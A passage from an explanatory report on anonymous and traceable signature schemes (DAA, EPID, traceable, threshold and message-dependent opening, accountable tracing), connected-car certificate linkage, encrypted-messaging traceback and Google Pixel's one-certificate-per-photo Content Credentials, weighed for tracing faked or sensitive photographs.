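Theft of the opening key would be just as serious for the photographer. A thief who also had the list of members could identify the signer of every picture the group had published. The authorities could create a new key for future pictures, but they could not change the encryption in files that people had already copied. The thief could not sign pictures in anyone's name, because full traceability holds even against an attacker with the opening key.

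The same would happen if somebody built a large enough quantum computer, since the scheme's encryption depends on the difficulty of working out exponents. Chator and colleagues list a group signature based on lattices, a kind of mathematics that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. By their formula, a signature for a group of ten million would take up almost 100 kilobytes, which is far too much for a car's emergency broadcast but acceptable in a photograph of several megabytes.

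In the 2004 scheme, members have no protection against an opener who misuses the power to identify signers. Cryptographers have since published ways to divide or restrict that power.

### Use in cameras and AI tools

Chator and colleagues include no camera or AI image tool among the deployments of group signatures they describe. The main ones they name are in computer security, in the Trusted Platform Module (a security chip) and Intel's SGX (a protected area inside a processor). The chip's scheme, Direct Anonymous Attestation, grew out of group signatures but has no authority that can identify the signer. The survey could have missed a product, but a camera maker could hardly keep such a scheme secret, because outsiders would need new software to check its signatures.

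Bobolz, Diaz and Kohlweiss (2024), in *Foundations of Anonymous Signatures*, also find that real-world adoption of group signatures and anonymous credentials is limited. They suggest that engineers rarely find a scheme with exactly the balance of privacy and disclosure they need, so they have to either adapt an existing scheme, which is error-prone, or give up the privacy. Chator and colleagues add that many published schemes have hardly any open-source code. The 2004 scheme does have efficient public implementations, so a camera maker that wanted an opener could start from existing code.

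## Direct Anonymous Attestation in security chips

Members of a group signature scheme have to trust the opener not to misuse its key. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes a scheme with no opener. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, adopted it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for laptops and other devices. The chip can prove that it is genuine, but nobody, including the issuer that certified the chip, can tell from the signature alone which chip made it. A verifier can still reject a compromised chip, and can sometimes recognise a chip it has dealt with before.

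### Why there is no opener

A bank may want evidence that a customer's login key is inside a real security chip. Each TPM could sign with its endorsement key, which its manufacturer has certified, but then everyone who received its signatures could link them. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) also considers giving every chip the same secret key. The chips would be indistinguishable, but once somebody extracted the key from one and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fakes.

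The Trusted Computing Group first tried a go-between called a Privacy CA. The chip makes a new key and sends it to the Privacy CA, which checks the chip's endorsement key and certifies the new one. The Privacy CA has to be available for every transaction, and if it shares its records with a website, the two can identify the chip. In *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004), Camenisch thought the need to trust the Privacy CA was the more serious problem, since it was unclear who would provide such a service.

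An opener, which can identify who made a signature, would have been another party that everyone had to trust. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, an Intel paper that extends the scheme, Brickell and Li (2007) say they also left out an opener because it could identify signers without their ever knowing, and they wanted to give users as much privacy as possible.

### Joining and signing

To join the group, a chip needs the issuer's signature on a secret number f, which the issuer must not see. Leaving out some details that save computing time, the steps are:

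1. The chip picks f at random and computes U = R^f × S^v′, where R and S are part of the issuer's public key and v′ is another random number.
2. It sends U to the issuer, proves that it formed U correctly, and uses its endorsement key to show that U comes from a genuine TPM.
3. The issuer picks a random number v″ and a prime e, computes A = (Z / (U × S^v″))^(1/e), where Z is also public, and sends back A, e and v″.
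4. The chip adds v′ and v″ to get v.

The chip now has numbers that satisfy

A^e × R^f × S^v = Z

All these calculations wrap round at a large number n, the product of two primes that only the issuer knows. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the root in step 3 without those primes, so only the issuer can issue certificates. The issuer knows which chip joined, but it has only seen f hidden inside U.

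The chip signs a message by giving a zero-knowledge proof that it has numbers satisfying the equation, with the message hashed into the proof. The issuer would recognise A, so the chip multiplies it by a random power of S to disguise it.

A TPM is a small chip, so the computer around it does part of the signing. The computer cannot sign without the chip, but malicious software on it could reveal the owner by adding an identifier to every message. Camenisch notes that anonymity returns once the owner removes the software.

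### Basenames and two websites

Every signature also contains a pseudonym,

K = H(basename)^f

The basename is a piece of text, such as a website's name, which H turns into a number the calculation can use. The chip proves that the f in K is the one the issuer certified, so it cannot make up a new pseudonym for each visit.

Suppose an insurer's website has H(basename) = 4 and a newspaper's has H(basename) = 3. One chip has f = 7 and another has f = 5. In this small example, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

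| | Pseudonym at the insurer | Pseudonym at the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with f = 7 | 4^7 = 8 | 3^7 = 2 |
| Chip with f = 5 | 4^5 = 12 | 3^5 = 13 |

If the insurer receives an 8 from one customer on Monday and an 8 from a customer with a different name on Friday, the same chip signed both times. If the insurer and the newspaper compare the numbers they received, the insurer has 8 and 12, the newspaper has 2 and 13, and they can't tell which numbers came from the same chip. With numbers this small, they could find the matches by trying every possible f, but in the parameters Camenisch suggests, f has about 208 binary digits.

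The basename determines which of a chip's signatures a website can link. A chip can use a new random base for every signature so that nobody can link them. Camenisch warns that users would have almost no privacy if every website used the same base. A website could also change its basename every day, which would let it link a chip's signatures only within the same day.

Random bases make abuse easier because someone who has extracted one chip's key can open many accounts at the same institution. Brickell and Li's slides *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)* therefore recommend named bases for registering accounts. Citibank could keep the same basename permanently, while Netflix could change its basename daily, which would still stop two machines from using the same extracted key on the same day. Camenisch objected in 2004 that named bases let a website link the visits of honest users, which the Privacy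 CA had prevented as long as it kept its records private.

This arrangement doesn't suit published photographs well. A website can choose a basename for its own visitors, but a photograph may reach thousands of verifiers, and the device has to choose the base when it signs. If the device used a random base each time, no verifier could link two of its pictures, but if it used one basename for all of them, anyone could, as with Nikon's certificates.

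### Excluding a chip whose secret has leaked

If somebody extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can blacklist it. For each f on the list, the verifier computes H(basename)^f and rejects the signature if the result equals K. If 7 is on the list, the insurer in the example computes 4^7, gets 8 and rejects the signature. The check also works with random bases, because each signature includes its base. The verifier must do one exponentiation for each entry. No authority has to approve the list, because anyone who has f and the rest of the chip's certificate can check that the issuer signed it.

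The same calculation works on old signatures, so once f is public, anyone can link everything the chip has ever signed. Brickell and Li accept this loss of privacy for corrupt users who expose their own keys, but the owner of a stolen laptop would suffer it too.

A leaked key also weakens the evidence against its owner. In the US National Security Agency presentation *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Benoy (2011) considers schemes that let members choose their own secret when they join. Somebody else could then enrol with the leaked secret, and both people's signatures would seem to come from one member. The owner can therefore deny any signature made after the key appeared on the list.

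The blacklist is useless against a thief who extracts f and keeps it private. A website that uses a named base can still block that chip's pseudonym, but other websites can't use the block because the chip has a different pseudonym at each one.

### Excluding whoever made a known signature

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Brickell and Li's extension, can exclude such a chip without anyone knowing f or the chip's identity. In an example from their slides, a customer's device registers a login key with Citibank and signs the registration. The private half of the login key later turns up in malware. That half should never have left the device, so the bank has good evidence that somebody has broken into the hardware. The bank reports the signature to a revocation manager, which checks the evidence and adds the signature's base and pseudonym to a public list. Every group member must then prove with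 each new signature that it did not make the listed one.

For a listed base B1 and pseudonym K1, the proof works like this:

1. The signer picks a random number r and computes P = B1^r, Q = K1^r and T = P^f.
2. It proves that it used the same r for P and Q, and that the f in T is also the one in its new pseudonym.
3. The verifier checks that Q and T are different.

If the signer had made the listed signature, K1 would equal B1^f, so Q and T would both equal B1^(f × r). Suppose the list contains the insurer's base, 4, and the first chip's pseudonym, 8, and the signer picks r = 3. Then P = 18 and Q = 6. The chip with f = 5 passes because it gets T = 3, which differs from Q, while the chip with f = 7 gets T = 6 and cannot pass. In practice, a revoked chip checks the list first and stops, and the verifier cannot tell whether the chip was revoked or was never a member.

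The signer and the verifier both have to do this work for every entry on the list. In the 2007 scheme, each performs about six exponentiations per entry. A later version needs three from the signer and two from the verifier, which Brickell and Li put at less than 10 milliseconds per entry. At 10 milliseconds, a list of 200 entries would take two seconds. If 2% of ten million phones were on the list, it would have 200,000 entries and take more than half an hour. The signer can do most of its share in advance, but the signature also gets longer with every entry. Benoy warned that such lists might not scale well. A later paper, *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Efficient Verifier-Local Revocation for Subscription System*, proposes an alternative design and describes the existing schemes as impractical beyond a fairly modest list.

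Brickell and Li suggest dividing the members into groups of 10,000, which keeps each group's list to at most 200 entries if no more than 2% are revoked. But a signature reveals its signer's group, which alone cuts the anonymity set from ten million to 10,000. In the example of the crushed door, the phone's model, the time and the town left about 50 phones out of ten million. If the phones in each group were spread evenly, combining those clues with the group would usually leave only the phone that took the picture. Alternatively, when the list gets too long, the issuer can start a new group and admit every old member who proves that they are not on the list.

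The list also doesn't affect existing signatures. Suppose a fraudster's phone has signed 40 fake pictures with random bases, and an insurer gets one of the signatures added to the list. The phone can no longer produce acceptable signatures, but the other 39 pictures still pass, and nobody can tell that they came from the same phone. Nikon's revocation, by contrast, also applied to pictures that cameras had already signed, provided the verification tool checked for it.

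### Tracing people with the list

A proof that a signer made none of the listed signatures reveals a little information. Benoy warns that someone who manipulates the list may be able to link members to their signatures. A website could also submit a visitor's pseudonym to the list, and the visitor could then no longer sign anywhere else.

Brickell and Li's defence is that members can see the list. The revocation manager must check that each entry comes from a valid signature, and a device responds only to lists the manager has signed. A user whose device is not on the list can be sure that nobody, including the issuer and the manager, is tracing it, which is better protection than a group signature with an opener provides.

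It depends on the device notifying its owner, though. The slides also propose EPID for government identity cards, with a watch list that works like a revocation list. The government would keep a pseudonym from each card when issuing it, and could add that pseudonym to the list if it later wanted to find the holder. The card would detect this, but a policy built into the card would determine when it notified the holder. The list would let the authorities notice when a person they already knew about next tried to use the card, but it would not identify who had made an old signature.

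### What an investigator can learn

An insurer that used its own basename could tell, without going to court, that one device had signed in under six customers' names, and could block that device. Two insurers with different basenames couldn't find a device that had made claims with both. With random bases, even one insurer couldn't link its own claims.

None of this identifies the signer. A court could order the issuer to hand over its list of the chips that joined, but the list would not show which chip made a given signature. The scheme also has no opening key that a court could demand or a thief could steal to identify signers.

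Investigators could learn more if they had seized the device. With EPID, if the revocation manager added a disputed signature to the list, the device that made it would stop signing. Some TPMs might allow a more direct test, because a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification let whoever controlled a computer check whether its chip had made an earlier anonymous signature. With some parameters, the flaw could also cut the scheme's security level from 128 bits to 85. Other researchers had already reported the flaw when *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a repair. By then, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the paper's changes and was reviewing the rest. Even if a test linked a signature to a chip, it would not identify the user.

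### Use in TPMs and Intel processors

The Trusted Computing Group put Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) into version 1.2 of the TPM specification and a faster form into version 2.0. Camenisch and colleagues report that manufacturers had implemented it in millions of chips, but this figure doesn't show how many people used it. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, doubted in a report that DAA would reach a mass audience while the specification still allowed a trusted third party instead, because content providers had no interest in anonymous customers. According to Brickell and Li's slides, TPM 2.0 left out EPID's list of revoked signatures.

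Intel used EPID for SGX, which lets a program run isolated from the rest of the computer. Intel gave each processor its own signing key in an EPID group and ran an online service that checked the signatures. Someone who sent data to a program in a remote data centre could then confirm that the program was running on genuine Intel hardware.

Server customers were the first to lose interest in EPID. Intel said in 2022 that its newest large server processors no longer supported it, mainly because data centres had moved to a method that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025. By then, many products that used it were no longer supported, and newer products worked only with the other method. Chator and colleagues' survey, which lists SGX as a deployment, came out the same month.

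Intel did not cite abuse by anonymous signers or a failure of the cryptography as a reason for the closure. A company that runs its own data centre has little need to hide which of its servers signed a message, so the closure is weak evidence about what phone owners or photographers would want.

The replacement uses ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature. Intel supplies certificates and open-source software, and customers can build their own checking services or pay for a hosted one, Intel Trust Authority. A user named Armin acknowledged on Intel's forum that the switch meant losing some privacy guarantees. Revocation has also gone back to ordinary certificates, and Intel says in recent release notes that it enlarged part of its checking software to fit long revocation lists.

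## Published ways to limit who can trace and when

Few investigations need an opener that can identify the signer of every picture. An insurer wants to find one dishonest driver's pictures, and a court usually wants the source of one image. Cryptographers have published schemes that narrow what can be traced, require a second authority's consent, or let members find out afterwards whether anyone could trace them. Engineers have designed a certificate system for cars in which no single organisation can track a vehicle.

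### Tracing one member and nobody else

Suppose the opener has identified the phone that signed the picture of the crushed door, and the insurer wants to know whether that phone also signed pictures in 10,000 other claims. In *Traceable Signatures* (2004), Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung proposed a way to find out without opening all 10,000 signatures.

When a phone joins the group, the manager stores a record of the exchange. The manager can later use that record to compute a tracing trapdoor, a secret value for recognising one phone's signatures. It gives the trapdoor to clerks, who use it to test whether each signature came from that phone. The clerks can work in parallel on files they already hold, and they learn nothing about who made the signatures that don't match.

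The clerks' test resembles the blacklist check in Direct Anonymous Attestation, but it uses the trapdoor instead of a security chip's leaked secret. Verifiers could run the blacklist check on a chip's signatures only after somebody had extracted its secret, whereas the manager here can release a trapdoor at any time. The phone also has a second secret that the manager never learns, so neither the manager nor the clerks can sign in its name.

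The manager also keeps an ordinary opening key and can compute a trapdoor for any member. Traceable signatures therefore protect honest customers' anonymity when an honest manager investigates someone else, but they do not restrain a dishonest manager. The trapdoor also never expires, so a clerk who keeps a copy can go on linking a phone's pictures after the investigation has cleared its owner.

*Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) describes a related system of anonymous tags in which an authority can publish a token that links all of one user's tags without revealing the user's identity. That might be enough for an insurer looking for a shared source, since its clerks don't need to know whose phone it is. The paper's own scheme, used for transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, still has an opener that can identify any member.

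Testing millions of signatures one by one takes time. *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, by Libert and Yung, discusses an alternative by Chow, in which the tracer computes a tag for each of the suspect's signatures and sends the tags to whoever holds the files, such as an insurer, who then only has to look for matches. However, Chow's scheme guarantees anonymity for only a fixed number of signatures from each honest member. Libert and Yung's own scheme keeps the slower test and produces signatures of less than 2.6 kilobytes, or 3 kilobytes with a stronger form of anonymity.

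Traceable signatures also let members claim their own work. A photographer who has escaped from a hostile government could prove they took one published picture and leave the others anonymous. With earlier group signatures, the photographer would have needed to store the random numbers behind every signature. Libert and Yung noticed that a dishonest member might copy somebody else's claim, so they tied each claim to a public key the member had already registered.

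If a phone's keys are enough to claim a picture, police who seize the phone can use them to check whether it signed that picture. Full anonymity, as Bellare and colleagues defined it for group signatures, rules out such a check.

### Requiring a second authority's consent

Threshold opening divides the opening key among several authorities, so that a set number of them, say two out of three, must cooperate to use it. Suppose the key is 3. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, 4, and gives the authorities 3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 8 = 11 and 3 + 12 = 15. Any two of these shares are enough to recover the key. For example, the first two give 2 × 7 − 11 = 3. In the real scheme, the numbers wrap round at a large prime, and one share reveals nothing about the key.

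The authorities do not have to reassemble the key to use it. To open a signature in Boneh and colleagues' 2004 scheme, the opener raises an element T1 to a secret power. If that power is 3, the first authority can compute T1^7 and the second T1^11, and together they get

(T1^7)^2 / T1^11 = T1^3

Cryptographers have published a version of the 2004 scheme that divides the issuer's key as well as the tracing key, so no single official can enrol a fake phone whose signatures trace to nobody.

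The authorities have to repeat the joint calculation for every signature they open. Libert and Joye suggest in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* that this could become a bottleneck. In their example, metro passengers anonymously sign the current date and time to show that they have paid. If the police investigating a crime want to know who used one line during a particular period, the authorities might have to open hundreds of signatures.

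Message-dependent opening, an idea that Libert and Joye credit to Sakai and others, handles this case better. It adds an authority called the admitter, which can produce a token for a single message. To identify a signer, the opener needs both its own key and the token. Once the admitter releases the token for 8.15 on Tuesday morning, the opener can identify everyone who signed that message without contacting the admitter again. Passengers who signed at other times remain anonymous, even to the opener.

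The scheme encrypts the signer's identity twice. The inner layer uses identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an e-mail address, can serve as a public key. Here the text is the message, and the admitter's token is the matching decryption key. The outer layer uses the opener's public key, so the admitter cannot identify the signer without the opener.

In an earlier version, anonymity held only if the admitter released no more than a preset number of tokens. Libert and Joye removed that limit, but for a group of a million members, each signature takes up 68 kilobytes, about twice as much as before.

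In the metro example, one token can cover hundreds of passengers because they may all sign the same date and time. Two phones hardly ever sign identical picture data, so a token for photographs would usually cover only one picture. An insurer with seven suspicious claims would need seven tokens. This protects photographers, because an order to trace a picture of a crushed door could not also expose the source of a protest video. The protection depends on the admitter looking at each picture and refusing some requests.

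### Limiting what the opener learns

An investigator does not always need to know which device made a picture. In universal anonymous signatures, a framework by Bobolz and colleagues, the opener must announce in advance a function of the signer's public key, certified attributes and message. The signer encrypts only the result of that function and proves that it was calculated correctly. If the function returns the public key, the scheme behaves like an ordinary group signature. If the certificates recorded the country where each phone was sold, the function could instead return only the country.

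The opener has to prove that its result is correct, but it can open every signature addressed to it, so the members' privacy depends on how much the function reveals. Members can inspect the function before they sign, but if a verifier accepts only one opener, a member who objects to its function can only leave the picture unsigned.

### Letting members find out afterwards

Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, assume that nobody can be trusted with a central key. They expect a determined state to get hold of such a key eventually, even if its keeper is honest, because the state can compromise hardware, break into systems and coerce people. They argue that mass surveillance can be deterred if people are able to detect it.

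In accountable tracing signatures, the authority decides in advance which members it will be able to trace, and must later reveal its choice. Members renew their certificates regularly, for example when they pay a monthly phone bill. Each new certificate contains a key that the phone must use to encrypt its identity in every signature. The authority can decrypt identities encrypted with some of these keys but not others, and the owner cannot tell which kind the phone has received.

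A small example shows how the owner can check later. The scheme has two starting keys, each a pair of powers of g:

- Untraceable: (g^2, g^10). The second exponent is 5 times the first, and nobody knows the 5.
- Traceable: (g^3, g^21). The second exponent is 7 times the first, and the authority knows the 7, which is the decryption key.

To renew a certificate, the authority picks a random number, say 4, and raises both halves of one pair to that power. The phone receives either (g^8, g^40) or (g^12, g^84). In the real scheme the owner cannot work out the exponents, so the two look alike. When the secrecy period ends, the authority reveals the 4. The owner raises both halves of the untraceable pair to the fourth power and checks whether the result matches the key in the certificate. An authority that issued the traceable key could not claim it was untraceable by revealing a different number,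 because raising both halves to the same power never changes the multiplier.

In the basic version, the authority can trace only signatures made after it issues a traceable key. Kohlweiss and Miers compare this to putting a GPS tracker on a car. Such tracing would be of little use to the insurer, which suspects the driver only after receiving the picture. Kohlweiss and Miers also outline a version for past signatures, in which the authority can secretly recover part of the member's old key at the next renewal. The authority must later account for doing this, as in the basic version.

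The scheme could also make official statistics on surveillance more credible. Companies publish transparency reports on government requests, but outsiders cannot check the numbers. If the authority listed every certificate key in a public register, it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that no more than a stated fraction were tracing keys issued under secret orders, without revealing which ones.

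Kohlweiss and Miers acknowledge that someone who takes over the authority can trace people until someone detects the takeover. They advise against such a system unless the alternative is unaccountable access or no cryptographic protection at all. For Paquin's photographer, learning in March that a hostile government could read the signatures made in January might be too late. The signatures also take up 11 to 45 kilobytes, and Kohlweiss and Miers regard the scheme mostly as a proof of concept.

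The table applies the five designs to the crushed door and the pictures in the six other claims.

| | Who has to act | What they can learn | What other phone owners have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable signatures | The manager, then clerks | Which of the seven pictures a suspect phone signed | The manager will not trace them too |
| Threshold opening | A set number of authorities | The phone behind each picture they open | Enough authorities will refuse improper requests |
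| Message-dependent opening | The admitter and the opener | The phone behind each picture the admitter approves | The two will not collude |
| Universal anonymous signatures | The opener | Only the result of the announced function | The function reveals no more than necessary |
| Accountable tracing | The authority, usually before the phone signs | The phone behind each picture signed with a traceable key | Someone will make the authority reveal its choices |

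### How connected cars divide the records

Boneh and colleagues designed their group signatures partly for cars that broadcast safety warnings. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for the United States that protects drivers' privacy with ordinary certificates instead. An early version ran in the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a field trial. When the paper came out, the US Department of Transportation was preparing to use the fuller design in its Connected Vehicle pilot programme.

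A car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. If it always used the same certificate, roadside receivers could follow it across a city, so it receives at least 20 certificates for each week and switches between them, for example every five minutes. At full scale, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. The largest certificate system Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

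In the field trial, each certificate was valid for five minutes, so each car needed 105,120 certificates per year. Most drivers spend less than an hour a day commuting, so more than 95% of the certificates would have gone unused. Giving a car 20 certificates that are all valid for the whole week takes far less storage, but someone who breaks into that car's equipment can pose as 20 cars at once.

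Several organisations share the work of issuing certificates. A registration authority knows which car requested the certificates but cannot read the ones it passes on. The certificate authority that makes them does not know which car will receive them. The registration authority shuffles the requests, in batches of 10,000 or a day's worth, so that the certificate authority can't tell which requests came from the same car.

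This leaves a problem when a car misbehaves. If it has a three-year supply of certificates, there are 3,120 of them, and listing each one would make the revocation list enormous. Two linkage authorities solve this as follows:

1. Each linkage authority picks a secret random seed for the car and hashes it once for every week, so that each week's seed comes from the last.
2. From the week's seed, it computes one number for each of that week's certificates.
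3. The certificate authority combines the two linkage authorities' numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. From 1011 and 0110 it gets 1101, which goes into the certificate.
4. To revoke the car, both linkage authorities release their seeds for the current week. Other cars use the seeds to compute the numbers in all the revoked car's certificates from that week on, and ignore messages that carry them.

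Neither linkage authority can recognise the 1101 on its own, because it doesn't know the other's contribution. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the public still can't link the revoked car's journeys from earlier weeks. One pair of seeds replaces thousands of certificate numbers. Brecht and colleagues expect every car to have room for at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes.

An investigator can also link two messages without revoking the car. The misbehaviour authority, which handles complaints from other cars, sends the two messages' certificates to the certificate authority and gets back encrypted linkage data. It then asks one linkage authority whether the certificates belong to the same car, and the linkage authority can answer just yes or no. For revocation, the registration authority blocks the car from getting new certificates but does not tell the misbehaviour authority which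 car it is. The system can therefore link a car's messages and exclude the car without anyone looking up its owner.

The division works only if the organisations are independent of each other. Brecht and colleagues would bar any organisation from running both linkage authorities, or from running the certificate authority as well as a linkage authority or the registration authority. They also recommend signing requests, limiting how many the misbehaviour authority can make, and auditing the logs regularly.

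Photographs differ from car warnings in two ways that matter here. First, a braking warning is useless after a few seconds, so it does little harm if revocation doesn't affect old messages. A fake photograph can circulate for years, and the insurer cares only about pictures the phone has already signed. Second, false car messages are easier to catch. If a car reports its position as three metres to the left of where it is, nearby cars can detect the error and report it, whereas nobody was beside the driver's door to check the dent.

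### Waiting for enough complaints

An encrypted messaging service cannot read what its users send, so it has to rely on them to report false stories. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) presents FACTS, a system designed to let a service find the source of a widely shared falsehood without exposing private messages. FACTS reveals the source only after roughly a set number of complaints. In an earlier design that the paper criticises, a single complaint could reveal the source, so a government agent who received a leaked document could unmask the leaker.

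When someone writes a new message, the service signs a tag containing the sender's encrypted identity and a hash of the message. The service receives only the hash of the message, which includes a random number so that the service cannot guess the text. The tag stays with the message when someone forwards it.

The service must also count complaints without learning which message they concern. It keeps a single table of bits, all initially 0, and each message corresponds to a random selection of positions in the table. A user who complains about a message changes one of its bits from 0 to 1. Each user may change only certain positions, so one person cannot fill in all of a message's bits. If none of those positions can be used for the message, the user changes an unrelated bit instead. The service sees a bit change but cannot tell which message it belongs to. When enough of a message's bits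 are 1, the app of the next user to complain about it sends the message and its tag to the service, which decrypts the sender's identity.

The count is approximate because messages share the table. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, with thresholds from 100 to 1,000, the average error was at most about 3.5%. The table takes up 12 megabytes for a million complaints, and sending a message takes about a tenth of a second longer. The service learns who complains and when. The scheme also relies on the service to identify sources honestly, because the service holds the signing key and could attach anyone's identity to a message.

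FACTS protects a leak that only a few people receive, but it would not help the insurer, since a fake claim goes to a single company. It is better suited to disinformation that thousands of people see. But thousands may also see a genuine video of police violence, and supporters of the police could complain about it in large numbers. Liu and colleagues admit that a big enough group of dishonest users can expose the sender of a harmless message. They suggest limiting how often each user can complain and having people review a message before the service acts on it. An outside auditor, instead of the service, could hold the decryption key. However, whoever holds the key can already identify the sender by the time a reviewer sees the message.

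### When one government can compel everyone

Splitting a key or a record among several bodies protects people only while some of those bodies can refuse to cooperate. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this openly and describes a Chinese identity system for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. Two of the paper's four authors work for organisations that operate the system, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026.

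In the scheme that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, the Ministry of Public Security knows the verified identities of the people behind the agents, but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government agency, knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, but not who the person is. Websites and trading partners know neither. Nothing mathematical prevents the two agencies from combining their records, so a state that can compel both can identify the person behind any agent.

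They reply that threshold cryptography has the same limit if all the holders of the key are in one country. They also argue that compelling two agencies leaves a procedural record in both, while cryptographic keys might be combined secretly without leaving one. Requiring two agencies is some improvement on a single record-keeper, such as Apple for its camera sensors, because one order is no longer enough to trace someone. But a record deters abuse only if a court or journalist can eventually see it, and a government that controls both agencies may also control access to their files.

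He and colleagues propose choosing between designs by asking whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat to the people concerned. The Chinese arrangement protects a small business that does not want every website to know its owner's name. It offers very little protection to Paquin's photographer, because there the threat is the state. Key-holders in several countries might protect the photographer better, if their governments do not cooperate.

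### Who decides what counts as misuse

A trapdoor works equally well against a fraudster and a journalist. Kiayias and colleagues assume that somebody has already established which member is misbehaving, and Kohlweiss and Miers assume that a warrant exists. In message-dependent opening, the admitter can consider the content of each message, but the scheme sets no criteria for approval. FACTS has a rule that a computer can apply, but the rule depends on how many people object to a message, not on whether the message is false.

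Bobolz and colleagues mention a scheme that builds a condition into the signature itself, so that the opener can identify a signer only if the signer's identity and the message fail a set test. They object that the scheme leaves "identity" abstract, which makes it hard to use in practice, and their own framework uses certified attributes instead. Even so, the test must be computable from the signed data. It could check whether a press card had expired on the date of a photograph, but not whether a driver is lying about a door. People will have to judge most cases of fraud and disinformation, and the cryptography can only determine how many of them must agree and whether others can see what they did.

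### Edited copies

Websites shrink pictures, and users crop them and add captions. Each change alters the data, which is a problem for any method that depends on an exact message. An admitter's token for the original photograph would not match a version that an editing program had re-signed. Investigators could still request a token for the original signature if the program kept the old record, as C2PA allows, but without that record they would have no original signature to open.

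The effect on FACTS is worse, because the scheme can then mislead as well as fail. Every altered copy is a new message with its own tag and its own count of complaints. If the threshold is 1,000 and five versions of a false picture each attract 900 complaints, the service has received 4,500 complaints and still cannot find a source. If one version does reach the threshold, the tag identifies whoever first sent that version, who may only have cropped a picture received from a friend.

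Liu and colleagues point out that, with exact matching, FACTS avoids the false alarms of automatic detection, which can occur when two different files produce the same hash. Libert and Joye suggest combining two kinds of tracing. Investigators could first use a token to identify who signed one suspicious message, then use that member's trapdoor to find their other signatures. The second step does not depend on what the pictures show, so it would find both the picture of the crushed door and a fake photograph of a flooded kitchen, as long as both files still had the phone's signature.

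## Google Pixel's one certificate per photo

Google's Pixel 10, a phone announced in 2025, uses a new certificate for every photograph, much as connected cars switch certificates every few minutes so that roadside receivers cannot follow them. The design needs no group signatures, and ordinary C2PA tools can check the pictures. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Google's own account of the system, Lynch and Hanna (2025) promise that nobody else, including Google, can use the credentials to link a user's pictures to the user or to one another. Paquin points out that an issuer can recognise every certificate it grants, which casts doubt on the promise about Google.

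### How a photo gets its certificate

Pixel Camera, the phone's built-in camera app, signs every JPEG photo it takes. Each signature depends on these steps:

1. The phone creates a new pair of keys in its Titan M2 security chip, which strongly resists attempts to extract the private key.
2. Android Key Attestation, a feature of the phone's operating system, adds a signed statement about the new key. It confirms that the key is in the chip, that the phone started up with an approved version of Android, how recently the phone received security updates, and which app asked for the key.
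3. The phone sends the public key and the statement to Google's certificate authority, which checks them and issues a certificate.
4. The camera signs one photo with the private key and does not use that key again.

Lynch and Hanna explain that a certificate authority would more commonly ask users to log in, to keep out fraudulent requests. Google decided against this because it would have created a record of which user received which certificate. The attestation statement shows that the request comes from a genuine app on a genuine phone, so the authority doesn't need to know whose phone it is.

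The camera can also sign without an internet connection. Since the certificate authority is online, the phone presumably collects some certificates in advance. It also makes its own trusted time-stamps, using a clock that the user cannot adjust, in a secure part of the processor. The phone sets this clock when it is online, and the clock keeps running as long as the phone stays on. A thief who stole a Pixel in June couldn't make a fake look like a May photograph just by changing the date in the phone's settings.

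### Camera photos and AI edits

Many companies attach Content Credentials mainly to AI-generated pictures, but the Pixel also attaches them to ordinary photos. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the phone labels each ordinary photo a "computational capture" and gives pictures edited with its AI tools a separate label. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that unlabeled pictures are real if only AI pictures have labels.

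If a picture already has valid Content Credentials, Google Photos, the company's app for storing and editing pictures, adds to them after any edit, even a crop. If the picture has none, Photos signs it only after an AI edit. The driver who used Photos' AI tool to make the car door look crushed would get a signed picture whether or not the original had credentials.

Photos may also use each certificate only once, but this is less certain. Lynch and Hanna describe a single design for both apps and state the one-image rule without exceptions, but they never confirm it separately for Photos. Google's help page for the app doesn't mention the rule either. The page describes signing on "mobile devices" and includes iPhones in its instructions, but iPhones have neither Android Key Attestation nor a Titan M2 chip. Google would need another way to approve requests from them, and the page doesn't describe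 one. The rule clearly applies to the Pixel's camera and probably to Photos on a Pixel.

Even where the rule holds, certificates can still link some edited pictures. Suppose the driver photographs the dented door once and makes three edits, showing a crushed door, a broken window and a missing mirror, for claims with three insurers. Photos signs each edit with a new certificate. But if each file also keeps the camera's original record, all three contain the same camera certificate, and insurers who compared the files could tell that they came from one photograph. If the driver took three separate photographs instead, no certificate would link the files.

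Google has since extended Content Credentials beyond the Pixel 10's still photos. Google Photos now handles them for video, and Android Authority reported in September 2026 that Google Messages can display a file's credentials. In *Introducing Credentio*, Hanna (2026) counts nearly 40 Google products that meet the C2PA standard and tens of billions of generated files. Those figures are weak evidence of how widely one-use certificates are used, because a web service can sign every customer's files with the same company key. The post also introduces free software that checks credentials entirely on the user's computer, so an investigator can check a sensitive file without sending it to Google.

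### The part that rests on mathematics

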